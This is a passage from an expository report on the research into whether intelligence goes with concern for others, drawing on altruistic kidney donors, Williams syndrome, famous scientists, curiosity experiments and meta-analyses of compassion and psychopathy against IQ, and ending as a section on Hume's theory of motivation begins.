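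Even unusually generous donors keep most of their income. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026), donors reported giving about 10% of their income to charity, compared with about 4% in the comparison group. Someone with no interest in their own comfort could give far more.

Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023) tested whether donors start out as selfish as anyone and overcome it by willpower. In *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, they scanned people making discounting choices. Activity in brain regions involved in social decisions rose and fell with the value that the formula predicted each person would place on someone else's welfare. The researchers concluded that donors value strangers more to begin with than other people do. Georgetown University,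 in its account of the study, said that donors "sincerely care", which a brain scan cannot show.

Most people sometimes put someone else first. In *Social discounting of pain*, ordinary volunteers chose whether they or another person, taken from a list ordered by closeness, would feel pain. The volunteer's pain would be the more severe in half of the choices, and the other person's in the rest. Volunteers took the pain themselves about 60% of the time when the other person was the one closest to them. Their choices were about even by person 5 on the list, and mostly favoured themselves by person 45. Kidney donors seem unusual in how far down such a list their concern reaches.

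These findings suggest that donors have roughly normal self-interest and unusually wide concern for others, but most of the evidence on their self-interest is indirect. A better test would be a game like the one with the handgrip, in which donors work for money that only they will receive. The samples may also exclude the most extreme cases, because hospitals screen prospective kidney donors and would probably turn away people who did not care what happened to themselves. These studies therefore can't show whether an intelligent person could have no self-interest.

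### How donors compare on intelligence

The brain-scan studies compared donors with people of similar background, so a large difference in intelligence between them is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. In the study of six groups, 73% of the altruists had been to college, compared with 88% of the comparison group. Education is only a rough guide to intelligence, because many things besides ability affect who goes to college.

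Law and colleagues measured reasoning more directly. They compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 119 effective altruists and 176 members of the general public. Effective altruists belong to a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, often by giving money to charities that help people far away. The effective altruists stood out for their reasoning and the organ donors for their empathy, but the donors gave up more for other people in the discounting task.

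Great generosity to strangers therefore doesn't seem to require unusual reasoning ability. People who reasoned better did tend to give more impartially, as did people with more empathy, but this doesn't mean that either ability is enough by itself. A good reasoner can work out which charity saves the most lives without wanting to give to it, and the effective altruists had already joined a movement devoted to helping.

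### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome lack a stretch of 26 to 28 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* gives prevalence estimates ranging from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 20,000 people. Most people with the syndrome have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. Average IQ scores are usually between 55 and 70, depending on the test and the sample. A single score obscures their uneven abilities, since they tend to speak relatively well but have trouble with spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks.

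They are strongly drawn to other people from early infancy, including strangers. The review *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* reports that they rate unfamiliar faces as more approachable than others their age do. They are also more likely to choose to approach faces that look untrustworthy. This can put them in danger, as SM's lack of fear may have done to SM.

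But *Anxiety in Williams Syndrome* calls anxiety the most common mental health problem in people with the syndrome, especially by adulthood. They often have phobias or worry about many things, though according to *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model*, they are rarely anxious about social situations. A man with the condition might be terrified of thunder yet cheerfully start talking to a stranger at a bus stop. So fear of people seems at least partly separable from fear of other things.

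At least one of the missing genes may contribute to this friendliness. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* found that mice missing one copy of that gene were also unusually sociable. The gene alone probably doesn't explain the whole condition, since people with the condition are missing more than two dozen other genes.

Williams syndrome and psychopathy look like a double dissociation between intelligence and concern for others. Some people with psychopathy have normal intelligence but little concern for others, while people with Williams syndrome have low intelligence but great warmth. If that warmth were the same concern that people with psychopathy lack, the two conditions would show that neither intelligence nor concern requires a normal level of the other.

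However, people can be sociable without being concerned for others. Someone can love company without noticing when a companion is unhappy, and many people with psychopathy are charming and enjoy an audience. Researchers often describe people with Williams syndrome as empathic, but also report that they have trouble understanding others and holding a two-way conversation. Many are socially isolated despite their friendliness. To complete the double dissociation, researchers would need to show that people with Williams syndrome care about others' wellbeing, for example by measuring what they will give up to help someone.

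The friendliness of people with Williams syndrome may also be partly a result of their disability. *Williams syndrome*, a paper on intellectual ability and anxiety, reports that they often have trouble holding back impulses. Most people feel some urge to approach a friendly stranger but first consider whether it is safe. Someone who has trouble holding back would approach more strangers without liking them any better. The study of untrustworthy faces compared people of the same age, so it can't separate a stronger drive for company from weaker judgement. A comparison with people who have similar abilities but a different condition would be more informative.

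The social drive of people with Williams syndrome may even help them learn. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* found that they learned better when the feedback was social. How much they can learn in an experiment therefore depends partly on whether the task engages something they want, and a low score on a standard test may not reveal this.

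## People devoted to learning who seem to want little for themselves

Kidney donors seem to care about their own comfort much as other people do. A few famous scientists and mathematicians seem better candidates for high intelligence without self-interest. They ignored or turned down money and honours, and seemed to want only to understand something.

### Cavendish, Erdős and Perelman

Henry Cavendish (1731–1810), the chemist who identified hydrogen, was among the richest men in England. He wore shabby, old-fashioned clothes and ordered dinner by leaving a note for the housekeeper so he wouldn't have to speak to her. When his banker called about a very large sum lying idle in his account, Cavendish told him to invest it and stop bothering him. He left most of his work on electricity unpublished, although it included laws for which other people later became famous.

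Cavendish gave up very little, since he had more money than he could spend. He guarded his solitude, though he dined regularly with other members of the Royal Society. He may have cared about credit too. In the 1780s, he, James Watt and Antoine Lavoisier each had a claim to the discovery that water is a compound. Cavendish let his assistant add a passage to his paper saying that a friend had told Lavoisier about Cavendish's experiments.

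The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) had no home or permanent job for most of his career, and travelled from one colleague's house to the next with a suitcase. He wrote about 1,500 papers with some 500 co-authors. He kept $720 of his $50,000 Wolf Prize and gave the rest away. He took amphetamines for years to help him work. He once stopped for a month to win a $500 bet with a friend, then complained that the bet had delayed progress in mathematics by a month.

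But he was devoted to his mother and loved company. He also cared about credit at least once. In 1949 he and Atle Selberg fell out over how to share credit for a new proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. They published separately.

Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes that had been open for a century. He posted the proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. He turned down the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and in 2010 a million-dollar prize, while living modestly with his mother in St Petersburg. He said the 2010 prize was unfair because Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit. By then he had left his job and reportedly given up mathematics, partly in disgust at colleagues who tolerated dishonesty,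 which would suggest that he cared more about fairness than about learning.

We know about these men's habits because the habits were odd enough to make good stories. Many stories about Cavendish come from a biographer born eight years after he died. Someone arguing the opposite could choose Isaac Newton, who, as president of the Royal Society, secretly wrote its ruling that he had invented calculus before Leibniz. Biographers also tend to miss the people who would be the best examples. A brilliant person with no interest in recognition might never publish, and Cavendish's electrical work sat among his papers until James Clerk Maxwell edited it in 1879.

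All three men also had help, and it is easier to neglect your own interests when someone else looks after them. Servants ran Cavendish's house, and friends handled much of Erdős's money and paperwork.

### Studies of eminent scientists

Roe (1952), in *A Psychologist Examines 64 Eminent Scientists*, interviewed and tested 20 biologists, 22 physicists and 22 social scientists whom their colleagues considered leaders in their fields. The trait they most shared was absorption in their work. Many worked at night, at weekends and through holidays because there was nothing they would rather do. Roe describes the typical member of the group as a man who avoids parties and politics.

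This sounds like Erdős, but Roe chose people who had already won recognition and did not interview less successful colleagues for comparison, so her results can't show whether eminent scientists want recognition less than other scientists do. Her subjects were also all men under 61, and Roe (1953) kept that restriction in her later work.

*A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (Feist, 1998) combined earlier studies to compare more and less creative scientists, and also included studies of artists. It found that creative people in general were more ambitious, dominant and hostile than others. The table shows some of the differences between more and less creative scientists, taken from Matuschak's list of Feist's results in *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*. The size of each difference, *d*, is in standard deviations, a measure of how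 widely people's scores spread. The last column converts *d* into the number of random pairs, out of 100, in which the more creative scientist would score higher, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Trait | d | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.77 | 71 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.69 | 69 |
| Flexibility | 0.55 | 65 |
| Dominance | 0.53 | 65 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 61 |
| Openness to experience | 0.31 | 59 |

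If dominance had nothing to do with creativity, the figure would be 50. Creative scientists tend to be more dominant, but the difference is moderate, with many exceptions. "Hostile" may describe the artists better than the scientists, since the largest difference in the table is that creative scientists were more tolerant of other people's beliefs.

A later review, *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* (Roberts, Feist and colleagues, 2024), supports the less flattering picture. It concludes that creative scientists scored high on ambition and dominance and low on agreeableness. It also says that this research mostly concerns twentieth-century scientists and needs to be repeated with people other than older white men.

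### Whether the cleverest people seek power

The most creative scientists are more dominant than their colleagues, so LeCun's claim that the smartest people don't want to dominate others looks doubtful as a generalisation. LeCun also expects that AI will not want to dominate anyone.

However, Feist's results don't refute LeCun, because dominance on a personality questionnaire mostly means being assertive and ready to take the lead. A physicist who talks over others in seminars may have no wish to run a department or a country. Feist also compared scientists with one another, not with politicians or company directors, who may want power far more.

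More creative scientists aren't necessarily more intelligent. *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists*, a collection of research excerpts, quotes a 1981 review of creative artists, scientists, mathematicians and writers. As a group they scored very high on intelligence tests, but within the samples the correlation between intelligence and creative achievement ranged from −0.05 to 0.31. Enjoyment of hard thinking, which psychologists call *need for cognition*, is different from both, although people who have it tend to do somewhat better on ability tests.

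Dominance may also help people to *look* creative, because assertive scientists are probably better at getting funding and credit. In a 1980 study in the collection, Robert Helmreich and colleagues asked 196 academic psychologists how much they liked hard work, difficult tasks and beating other people. Those who liked hard work and difficult tasks published more papers and were cited more often. Those who liked beating other people also published more, but were cited less. Competitiveness may therefore increase the amount scientists publish more than it increases the value of their work to others.

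The evidence supports the claim that high intelligence doesn't by itself make people want power, which is a weaker claim than LeCun's. A few of Roe's scientists who avoided politics would be enough to support it. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that high intelligence makes people want power less.

### Curiosity as a drive

If people like Erdős want little for themselves, something else must motivate their work, probably curiosity. Curiosity counts as a drive because curious people seek knowledge for its own sake. In 1994, the economist George Loewenstein compared it to hunger. He argued that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. A little knowledge makes the gap more noticeable, as the smell of cooking makes people hungrier, and enough knowledge closes it.

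Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, tested this with 40 trivia questions. Nineteen students at the California Institute of Technology lay in a brain scanner, silently guessed each answer, and rated how curious they were and how confident in their guess. Their curiosity followed this formula, where P is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

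Students were most curious when they had a fair idea of the answer but could easily be wrong. The curve peaks at a confidence of about 46%. Measured in standard deviations from a student's own average, curiosity is about 0.51 when the student is half sure of the answer, −0.49 when the student has no idea (P = 0), and −0.88 when the student is certain (P = 1).

Kang and colleagues also found more activity in the left caudate nucleus when the students read questions that made them curious. The caudate is part of the *striatum*, a brain region that is active when people expect rewards such as money. But the striatum is also active when people concentrate or prepare to move, so the scans alone couldn't show that the students expected the answers to be rewarding.

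The researchers therefore tested whether people would give up tokens or time for answers. Ten students each had 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, so buying one answer meant doing without another. Another 20 had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer, and could skip it if they got bored. In 28 of the 30 students, greater curiosity clearly went with more spending or waiting. Students in the waiting group waited 3.7 seconds longer for each standard deviation of extra curiosity.

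Curiosity also helped people remember. In another experiment, 12 students came back after 11 to 16 days for a test they hadn't expected. They were more likely to remember the right answer to a question they had first guessed wrong if they had been curious about it.

In 2014 Matthias Gruber and colleagues connected the two findings. They scanned the brains of 19 people as they read trivia questions and waited about 14 seconds for each answer. During each wait, a photograph of a stranger's face appeared. In a surprise test, the participants remembered about 71% of the answers they had been curious about and 54% of the others. They also recognised slightly more of the faces shown while they were curious, about 42% compared with 38%, even though the faces had nothing to do with the questions. A later experiment, *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory*,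 found that the benefit for faces depends on when the face appears. The review *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* reports that curiosity improves memory more when the hippocampus, which stores new memories, and the lower part of the striatum are more active as people read the question.

Human brain studies have not always found that curiosity activates the lower striatum, although the review *Curiosity in childhood and adolescence* describes this finding as consistent. Kang's group found no activity in the nucleus accumbens, the main structure there. In January 2026, *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* reported that curiosity made no difference to activity in the nucleus accumbens or hippocampus while children were learning. The link may develop later, or small differences may be hard to detect in young children.

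### Risking a shock to learn a secret

A student who waits a few seconds for an answer hardly neglects his own interests. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would risk electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity or hunger. They showed 45 videos of magic tricks and 45 pictures of food to 32 people who had eaten nothing for at least two hours. The participants rated how much they wanted to know the secret of each trick or eat each item. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and they decided whether to gamble. Winning made them more likely to learn the secret or get the food after the experiment, while losing made them more likely to get shocks.

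People gambled more often when they were more curious or found the food more tempting, and curiosity and hunger had similar effects. In the statistical model, each one-unit rise in the curiosity or food rating multiplied the odds of gambling by about 2.1, and each one-unit rise in the risk of a shock multiplied them by about 0.46.

Curious participants seem to have understood the risk and accepted it. To test whether curiosity made people too optimistic, the researchers asked another 29 people to estimate their chance of winning before each decision. The curious ones gave about the same estimates as the others but still gambled more.

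Lau and colleagues then scanned 61 people. Around half saw magic tricks, the rest read trivia questions, and everyone also saw food. The nucleus accumbens was more active when people saw something they later gambled for. When they made the decision, the caudate was also more active if they accepted the gamble. The pattern was much the same for knowledge and food, although food affected this group's choices somewhat more.

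The researchers had set the shocks to be uncomfortable but not painful, and nobody received one after the first demonstration, though most participants expected to. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people left alone with their thoughts could give themselves real shocks of several kinds, and many later said they did so out of curiosity. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, where they had already been able to try each strength, as we would expect if they had wanted to know what the shocks felt like. A few people gave themselves hundreds of shocks, which is harder to explain by curiosity.

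People will also put up with bad feelings to learn something. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) studied people who want to know how an option they rejected would have turned out, even though the answer may make them feel regret.

### What a curious person still wants

Lau's volunteers still wanted to protect themselves. They gambled less as a shock became more likely, so they were weighing their own comfort against learning a magician's secret, and sometimes they chose the secret. Erdős may similarly have liked a comfortable house as much as anyone but liked mathematics much more. This explanation fits Perelman less well, because accepting a million dollars need not have taken him away from mathematics.

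The scans suggest, but can't prove, that wanting knowledge and wanting food rely on some of the same brain circuits. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* found activity in the striatum when people chose to look at images of death and violence, but warns against concluding that the choice was rewarding. People whose striatum no longer works would provide stronger evidence. The professor with auto-activation deficit, whose strokes damaged the caudate, part of the striatum, lost his love of reading along with his appetite. Losing both fits a shared system, though the strokes may have left his curiosity intact and stopped him from acting on it.

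The eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler argued that people can enjoy getting what they want only if they already want something other than the enjoyment. On this view, curious people aren't self-interested just because they enjoy finding things out. Erdős presumably enjoyed a good proof because he wanted to know whether the theorem was true, and that desire wasn't a concern for his own comfort or standing.

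A person with very little self-interest could still be strongly motivated. The people in this section are therefore poor examples of a mind that wants nothing, such as the idealised scientist that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed as a model for AI. They are also not clear examples of people who would neglect themselves, since someone who wanted only knowledge would still need to stay alive to pursue it.

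## Correlations between intelligence, kindness and callousness in large samples

SM, the kidney donors and Perelman each show that a combination of traits is possible, but not how common it is. To find out whether intelligent people tend to be kinder or more callous, researchers measure intelligence and kindness or callousness in many people and calculate a *correlation*, r, which runs from −1 to 1. The strongest correlation between kindness and general intelligence in this section is 0.26. At that level, if pairs of people were picked at random, the more intelligent person would also be the kinder one in about 58 of 100 pairs.

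Most of the figures come from *meta-analyses*, which average the results of many earlier studies and give larger samples more weight. This weighting usually makes the average more trustworthy, but one very large sample can determine the result.

### Compassion and Project Talent

The broadest of these projects is *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), a book by psychologists Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones. They grouped questionnaires under 79 personality traits and tests under 97 abilities, then calculated 3,543 average correlations between the traits and abilities. They corrected for imprecise measurement, which makes correlations look weaker than they are, but not for samples in which people's scores varied unusually little.

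*Agreeableness*, one of the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality, covers how considerate and cooperative people are. It has almost no correlation with general mental ability (−0.01, in 329,621 people from 375 samples). But opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so Stanek and Ones also looked at two parts of agreeableness. *Compassion* is close to what this report calls concern, and *politeness* is more about following the rules of good behaviour. Compassion had a correlation of 0.26 with general ability, in 357,568 people from 17 samples. Politeness had mostly negative correlations with narrower abilities, such as −0.16 with reasoning about quantities and −0.22 with knowledge of science.

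Stanek and Ones suggest that compassion earns people friends who help them in return, while politeness takes mental effort they could spend on other goals. Very able people may also have less need to be polite, because they can get what they want without it.

Both results depend heavily on Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students that included nearly everyone in the compassion analysis. When Stanek and Ones (2023) left that survey out, in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, an appendix to the book, the correlation fell from 0.26 to −0.01, though the other 16 samples had only 3,021 people in total. The correlation between compassion and *induction*, the ability to work out a rule from examples, fell from 0.13 to −0.05, even though 39 samples with more than 25,000 people remained.

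The politeness result has a similar weakness. The correlation between politeness and reasoning about quantities comes from 72,068 people but only three samples, so one or two of them must be very large. Among the 7,747 people who took tests of general ability, the correlation with politeness was zero.

The correlation of 0.26 is best treated as the finding of one very large study, Project Talent. It may still be accurate for the students surveyed, who were a representative sample of their generation. But they were all American teenagers describing themselves in the same survey, and adding a few thousand other people can't show whether the result holds for adults, other countries or other questionnaires.

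*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples totalling 162,636 people, but analysed each of the main personality questionnaires separately, because two scales with the same name may ask about different things. Agreeableness again had no correlation with general intelligence. The table shows the results for the narrower traits closest to kindness and self-interest.

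| Trait | Questionnaire | People | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Big Five Aspect Scales | 3,044 | 0.10 |
| Compassion | Big Five Inventory-2 | 1,477 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | NEO | 28,635 | −0.07 |
| Tender-mindedness | NEO | 28,635 | −0.05 |
| Altruism | HEXACO | 29,659 | −0.01 |
| Honesty-humility | HEXACO | 32,165 | 0.02 |
| Greed avoidance | HEXACO | 29,846 | 0.06 |

Intelligent people seem slightly kinder or slightly less kind depending on the questionnaire used. All the correlations are small, and the larger samples don't favour a positive one. Honesty-humility, the trait that best distinguished altruists from other people in the previous research on kidney donors, is almost uncorrelated with intelligence.

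Greed avoidance means having little interest in wealth, luxury and status, so it is the closest of these traits to a lack of self-interest. More intelligent people score very slightly higher on it. They may care less about money, or they may have enough that they don't think about it much.

Anxiety has a weak negative correlation with general ability (−0.07 in *Of Anchors & Sails*), and test anxiety has a stronger one (−0.20). Worry may lower people's scores, but people who usually do badly in tests also have more reason to worry. Either way, intelligent people don't seem to need more anxiety than others, which fits the case of Jo Cameron, who managed her life with hardly any.

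The enjoyment of hard thinking, the trait most reliably correlated with intelligence, has little to do with how people treat each other. Stanek and Ones describe this trait, called need for cognition, as a strong positive correlate of intelligence. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and a similar trait, openness to ideas. People who like thinking presumably get more practice at it, and people also tend to like what they are good at.

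### Whether callous people are cleverer

People with higher psychopathy scores have very slightly lower IQs on average, contrary to the popular image of the brilliant psychopath. One reason to expect a negative correlation is that low intelligence and psychopathy are both more common among people who commit crimes. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies published between 1965 and 2017 and found a correlation of −0.07 between IQ and total psychopathy. The final journal article of the same name (2019) gives the same figure, as does a 2018 version by Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, which used 105 correlations covering 27,094 people.

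A correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and IQ is tiny. In about 52 of 100 random pairs of people, the more psychopathic person would have the lower IQ. If two people's IQs differed by 15 points, the one with the higher IQ would score about half a point lower on average on Hare's 40-point psychopathy checklist.

The total score, however, combines several traits, some more relevant to empathy than others. The next table gives the correlations of the four parts of psychopathy with overall, verbal and non-verbal IQ in the 2019 preprint.

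| Part of psychopathy | Full IQ | Verbal IQ | Non-verbal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (charm, lying, conning) | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Affective (callousness, lack of remorse) | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Lifestyle (impulsivity, irresponsibility) | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Antisocial (poor self-control, crime) | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

The affective part, callousness, is the closest to a lack of concern, and callous people scored slightly lower on every kind of test. Charming and manipulative people scored slightly higher on full IQ, but not on verbal IQ, where we would most expect persuasive skill to show. The two effects cancel out when researchers combine charm and callousness into Factor 1, which had a correlation of 0.01 with full IQ. Someone who looked only at Factor 1 would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that callousness and intelligence are unrelated.

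The results for these parts are less certain than the result for the total. The correlations varied widely between studies, and some of those for full IQ could be due to chance, including those for the lifestyle and antisocial parts. Oddly, the correlation for full IQ sometimes falls outside the range of the verbal and non-verbal ones, probably because different studies reported different scores.

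A second meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* by Moritz Michels, covered 143 studies. The *dark triad* consists of psychopathy, narcissism (feeling superior to others) and Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation). Michels found a correlation of about −0.08 between intelligence and psychopathy. Much of this link came from Factor 2 of the checklist, which covers impulsive and criminal behaviour. Charm and manipulation had no relationship with intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues had also found a negative correlation between intelligence and Factor 2 (−0.09).

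Machiavellianism is in some ways a better test than psychopathy of whether intelligent people are more calculating in their own interest, because planning ahead is supposed to be part of the trait. But its correlation with intelligence was only 0.02, as was narcissism's, and both could easily be zero. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues had already found no consistent link between intelligence and any of the three traits in 48 samples. They rejected both the idea of the "evil genius" and the opposite idea, that people with these traits are less intelligent.

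An ordinary correlation could miss a small group of very clever psychopaths if most other psychopaths were below average in intelligence. Michels therefore obtained the original scores of 966 people from seven studies and tested whether a curve fitted them better than a straight line, but it hardly did. However, their average IQ was 93, so few of them can have been exceptionally intelligent, and the test provides little evidence about people who are.

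### Self-report, range restriction and schooling

Almost all the evidence on compassion comes from people describing themselves. Intelligent people can more easily work out which answer looks best and give it, which would make them seem kinder than they are. They may also hold themselves to a higher standard and rate themselves lower. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. Hare's psychopathy checklist avoids some of the problem because an assessor scores it, but a clever person may be better at charming the assessor.

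*Range restriction* makes correlations weaker. University students, for example, differ less in ability than the general population, so a study of students has less chance of detecting any trait that changes with ability. If researchers choose a sample on ability alone, they can estimate the effect with this formula:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the population, r′ is the correlation in the sample, and u is the spread of ability in the sample divided by the spread in the population. If the true correlation between ability and compassion is 0.26 and the students' ability scores are spread 60% as widely as the population's, the study would find a correlation of about 0.16. So range restriction might explain part of the gap between Project Talent and the smaller samples, but not all of it, because it shrinks a correlation without reducing it to zero.

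Prison samples could hide a real negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathic traits. Suppose that low intelligence and strong psychopathic traits each make a person more likely to end up in prison. Highly intelligent prisoners are then more likely than other prisoners to be there because of their psychopathic traits, so intelligent people would look more psychopathic in a prison sample than they do in the population as a whole.

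Most of the seven studies whose data Michels combined had correlations of around −0.1 between intelligence and psychopathy, but the correlation across all 966 people was −0.32. Michels suspects that each study covered too narrow a range of scores. Another possibility is that the studies recruited different kinds of people. If one group had higher IQs and lower psychopathy scores than another for reasons such as schooling, combining them could create a correlation that exists in neither group. Michels notes that when other researchers corrected for range restriction in 2016, their results hardly changed, so he gives more weight to the small correlation from the full set of studies.

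Schooling could make intelligence and kindness correlate even if neither affects the other. It raises scores on intelligence tests, and it may also teach children to cooperate, or at least to say that they care about others. Poverty and neglect could lower test scores and make people more callous. Researchers can compare people with the same amount of education, but intelligence affects how long people stay at school. If more intelligent people became kinder because they had more schooling, this comparison would hide a real effect of intelligence.

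### Giving and cooperating

Asking people what they would give comes a little closer to measuring behaviour. In 2018 the economist Armin Falk and colleagues published a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure altruism, they asked how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything back, and how much of a windfall they would donate. People who said they were good at maths tended to be more altruistic, trusting and patient, but also more willing to take revenge.

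A serious weakness of the survey is that this self-rating was its only measure of cognitive skill. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make them seem good at maths, generous and vengeful. The windfall was also imaginary. The survey's strength is its range of countries, since most psychological research uses people from a few rich ones. The links between skill and preferences differed from country to country, which would be surprising if intelligence had a fixed effect on kindness.

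In a 2019 study, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave students a test of reasoning with patterns and divided them into groups with higher and lower scores. Within each group, pairs of students repeatedly played a *prisoner's dilemma* for real money. Each player chose to cooperate or defect, and both choices determined how many points each player earned.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
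|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

In any one round, you earn more by defecting, whatever your partner does. But after each round there was a 75% chance of playing another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated would expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. If you defected in the first round and your partner never cooperated again, you would expect 50 points from that round and 25 from each of an average of three more rounds, or 125 in total.

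The two kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first, but over time the higher-scoring students came to cooperate far more than the lower-scoring ones. A completely selfish player who did the sum above would also cooperate if the partner was likely to retaliate, so these results alone don't show that intelligent people are kinder.

Two other results suggest that the students were working out which choices earned them the most. Intelligence mattered much more in games where a quick gain led to a later loss than in games without that conflict. More agreeable students cooperated more, but only for a while. If kindness had been the main reason for cooperating, we would expect it to have had a more lasting effect than intelligence.

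Some of the higher-scoring students may also have been kind, since the experiment didn't test what they would do when selfishness would benefit them. A better test would be a single anonymous gift to someone who could never repay it. Law and colleagues' study of organ donors came closer to this, and it linked impartial giving to both reasoning and empathy.

### Shared genes

If the same genes affected both empathy and intelligence, that might reveal a connection that ordinary correlations miss. Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to differences between people by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. In a 2020 meta-analysis of twin studies, Lior Abramson and colleagues estimated that genetic differences account for about 48% of the variation in emotional empathy and 27% in cognitive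 empathy.

These percentages don't show whether the genes involved also affect intelligence. To find out, researchers can test whether one twin's empathy predicts the *other* twin's intelligence, and whether it does so better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. They can also use genome-wide studies of unrelated people to test, across a very large number of common DNA variants, whether those that go with higher scores on one trait also go with higher scores on another. Both methods can produce a *genetic correlation*, which has the same scale as an ordinary one.

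Varun Warrier and colleagues published two genome-wide studies of empathy in 2018. Most participants were customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. In the first study, nearly 90,000 people looked at photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described what the person was thinking or feeling. Common genetic variants explained about 6% of the differences in their scores. Variants linked to higher scores also tended to be linked to higher cognitive ability and more education.

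That is evidence of a genetic link between intelligence and *cognitive* empathy, which is less surprising than a link with concern would be. Doing well on the test also requires a good vocabulary, because a person who can read a face may not know the word for its expression. So some of the shared genes may only affect how many words people know.

The second study used an empathy questionnaire that 46,861 people filled in about themselves. Common genetic variants explained about 11% of the differences in scores, and variants linked to lower empathy overlapped with those linked to autism. But the questionnaire mixes understanding other people with caring about them, so it can't show which of the two the genes affect.

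Even a real genetic correlation may make little difference to the traits we observe. Its contribution to the ordinary correlation is roughly

r_g × √(h₁² × h₂²)

where r_g is the genetic correlation and h₁² and h₂² are the shares of variation in the two traits that genes explain. Take 0.48 for emotional empathy and 0.50, a typical estimate, for intelligence. If the genetic correlation were 0.2, shared genes would contribute only 0.2 × √(0.48 × 0.50), or about 0.10, to the ordinary correlation. People's experiences could easily cancel that out, so an ordinary correlation near zero doesn't prove that the genes are separate.

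A genetic correlation of zero wouldn't prove that empathy and intelligence develop independently either. A gene could be essential to both traits but go undetected by these methods because it hardly varies between people, like blood oxygen among healthy students. Studies of common variants would also miss rare changes, such as the deletion that causes Williams syndrome.

### How rare the combination is

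A correlation between intelligence and compassion changes how many people are both very intelligent and very low in compassion. Suppose both traits follow a bell curve. About 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above average in intelligence (an IQ above 130), and about 2.3% are more than two standard deviations below average in compassion. If the traits were unrelated, the share of people in both groups would be 0.0228 × 0.0228, or about 5 in 10,000.

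With a correlation of 0.26, people two standard deviations above average in ability would be, on average, about half a standard deviation above average in compassion, so they would have to score further below what we expect to be in the coldest group. The share of people in both groups falls to about 0.8 in 10,000. The table compares the estimates per million people.

| Correlation with ability | Where the figure comes from | Very clever and very cold, per million |
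|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | Compassion, without Project Talent | 547 |
| 0 | No relationship | 518 |
| 0.10 | Compassion in Anglim and colleagues | 280 |
| 0.16 | Affective part of psychopathy, with the sign reversed | 183 |
| 0.26 | Compassion, mostly from Project Talent | 79 |

The choice of correlation matters more for extreme people than for moderate ones. A correlation of 0.26 reduces the share of people more than one standard deviation out on both traits by about half, from 2.5% to 1.2%. At two standard deviations, it reduces the share to less than a sixth. A weak correlation can therefore make a combination of extreme traits much rarer, even though it barely helps to predict what any one person is like.

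In a country of 50 million, the lowest figure in the table would still mean about 4,000 people who were both very clever and very cold, and the highest about 27,000. Even a correlation of 0.5, far stronger than any reported here, would leave about 150 such people.

These numbers are only illustrations, because real scores may not follow a bell curve at the extremes, where researchers have the least data. A score two standard deviations below average also only shows how a person compares with others, so someone in the least compassionate 2% of the population may still feel some concern for other people.

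## What philosophers conclude about reason and moral motivation

Suppose a very clever, unfeeling man judges that cheating his grandmother out of her savings would be wrong, then does it anyway without a qualm. Some philosophers think he must be reasoning badly. Others think his reasoning may be fine and that he just lacks a desire most people have.

### Hume's view and Smith's

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that belief alone does not move anyone to act. If you believe it is about to rain, you will take an umbrella only if you also want to stay dry. On this view, now called the *Humean theory of motivation*, an action requires a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it. Hume also thought that reasoning could not show a basic desire to be mistaken, because a desire does not describe the world and so cannot describe it wrongly.

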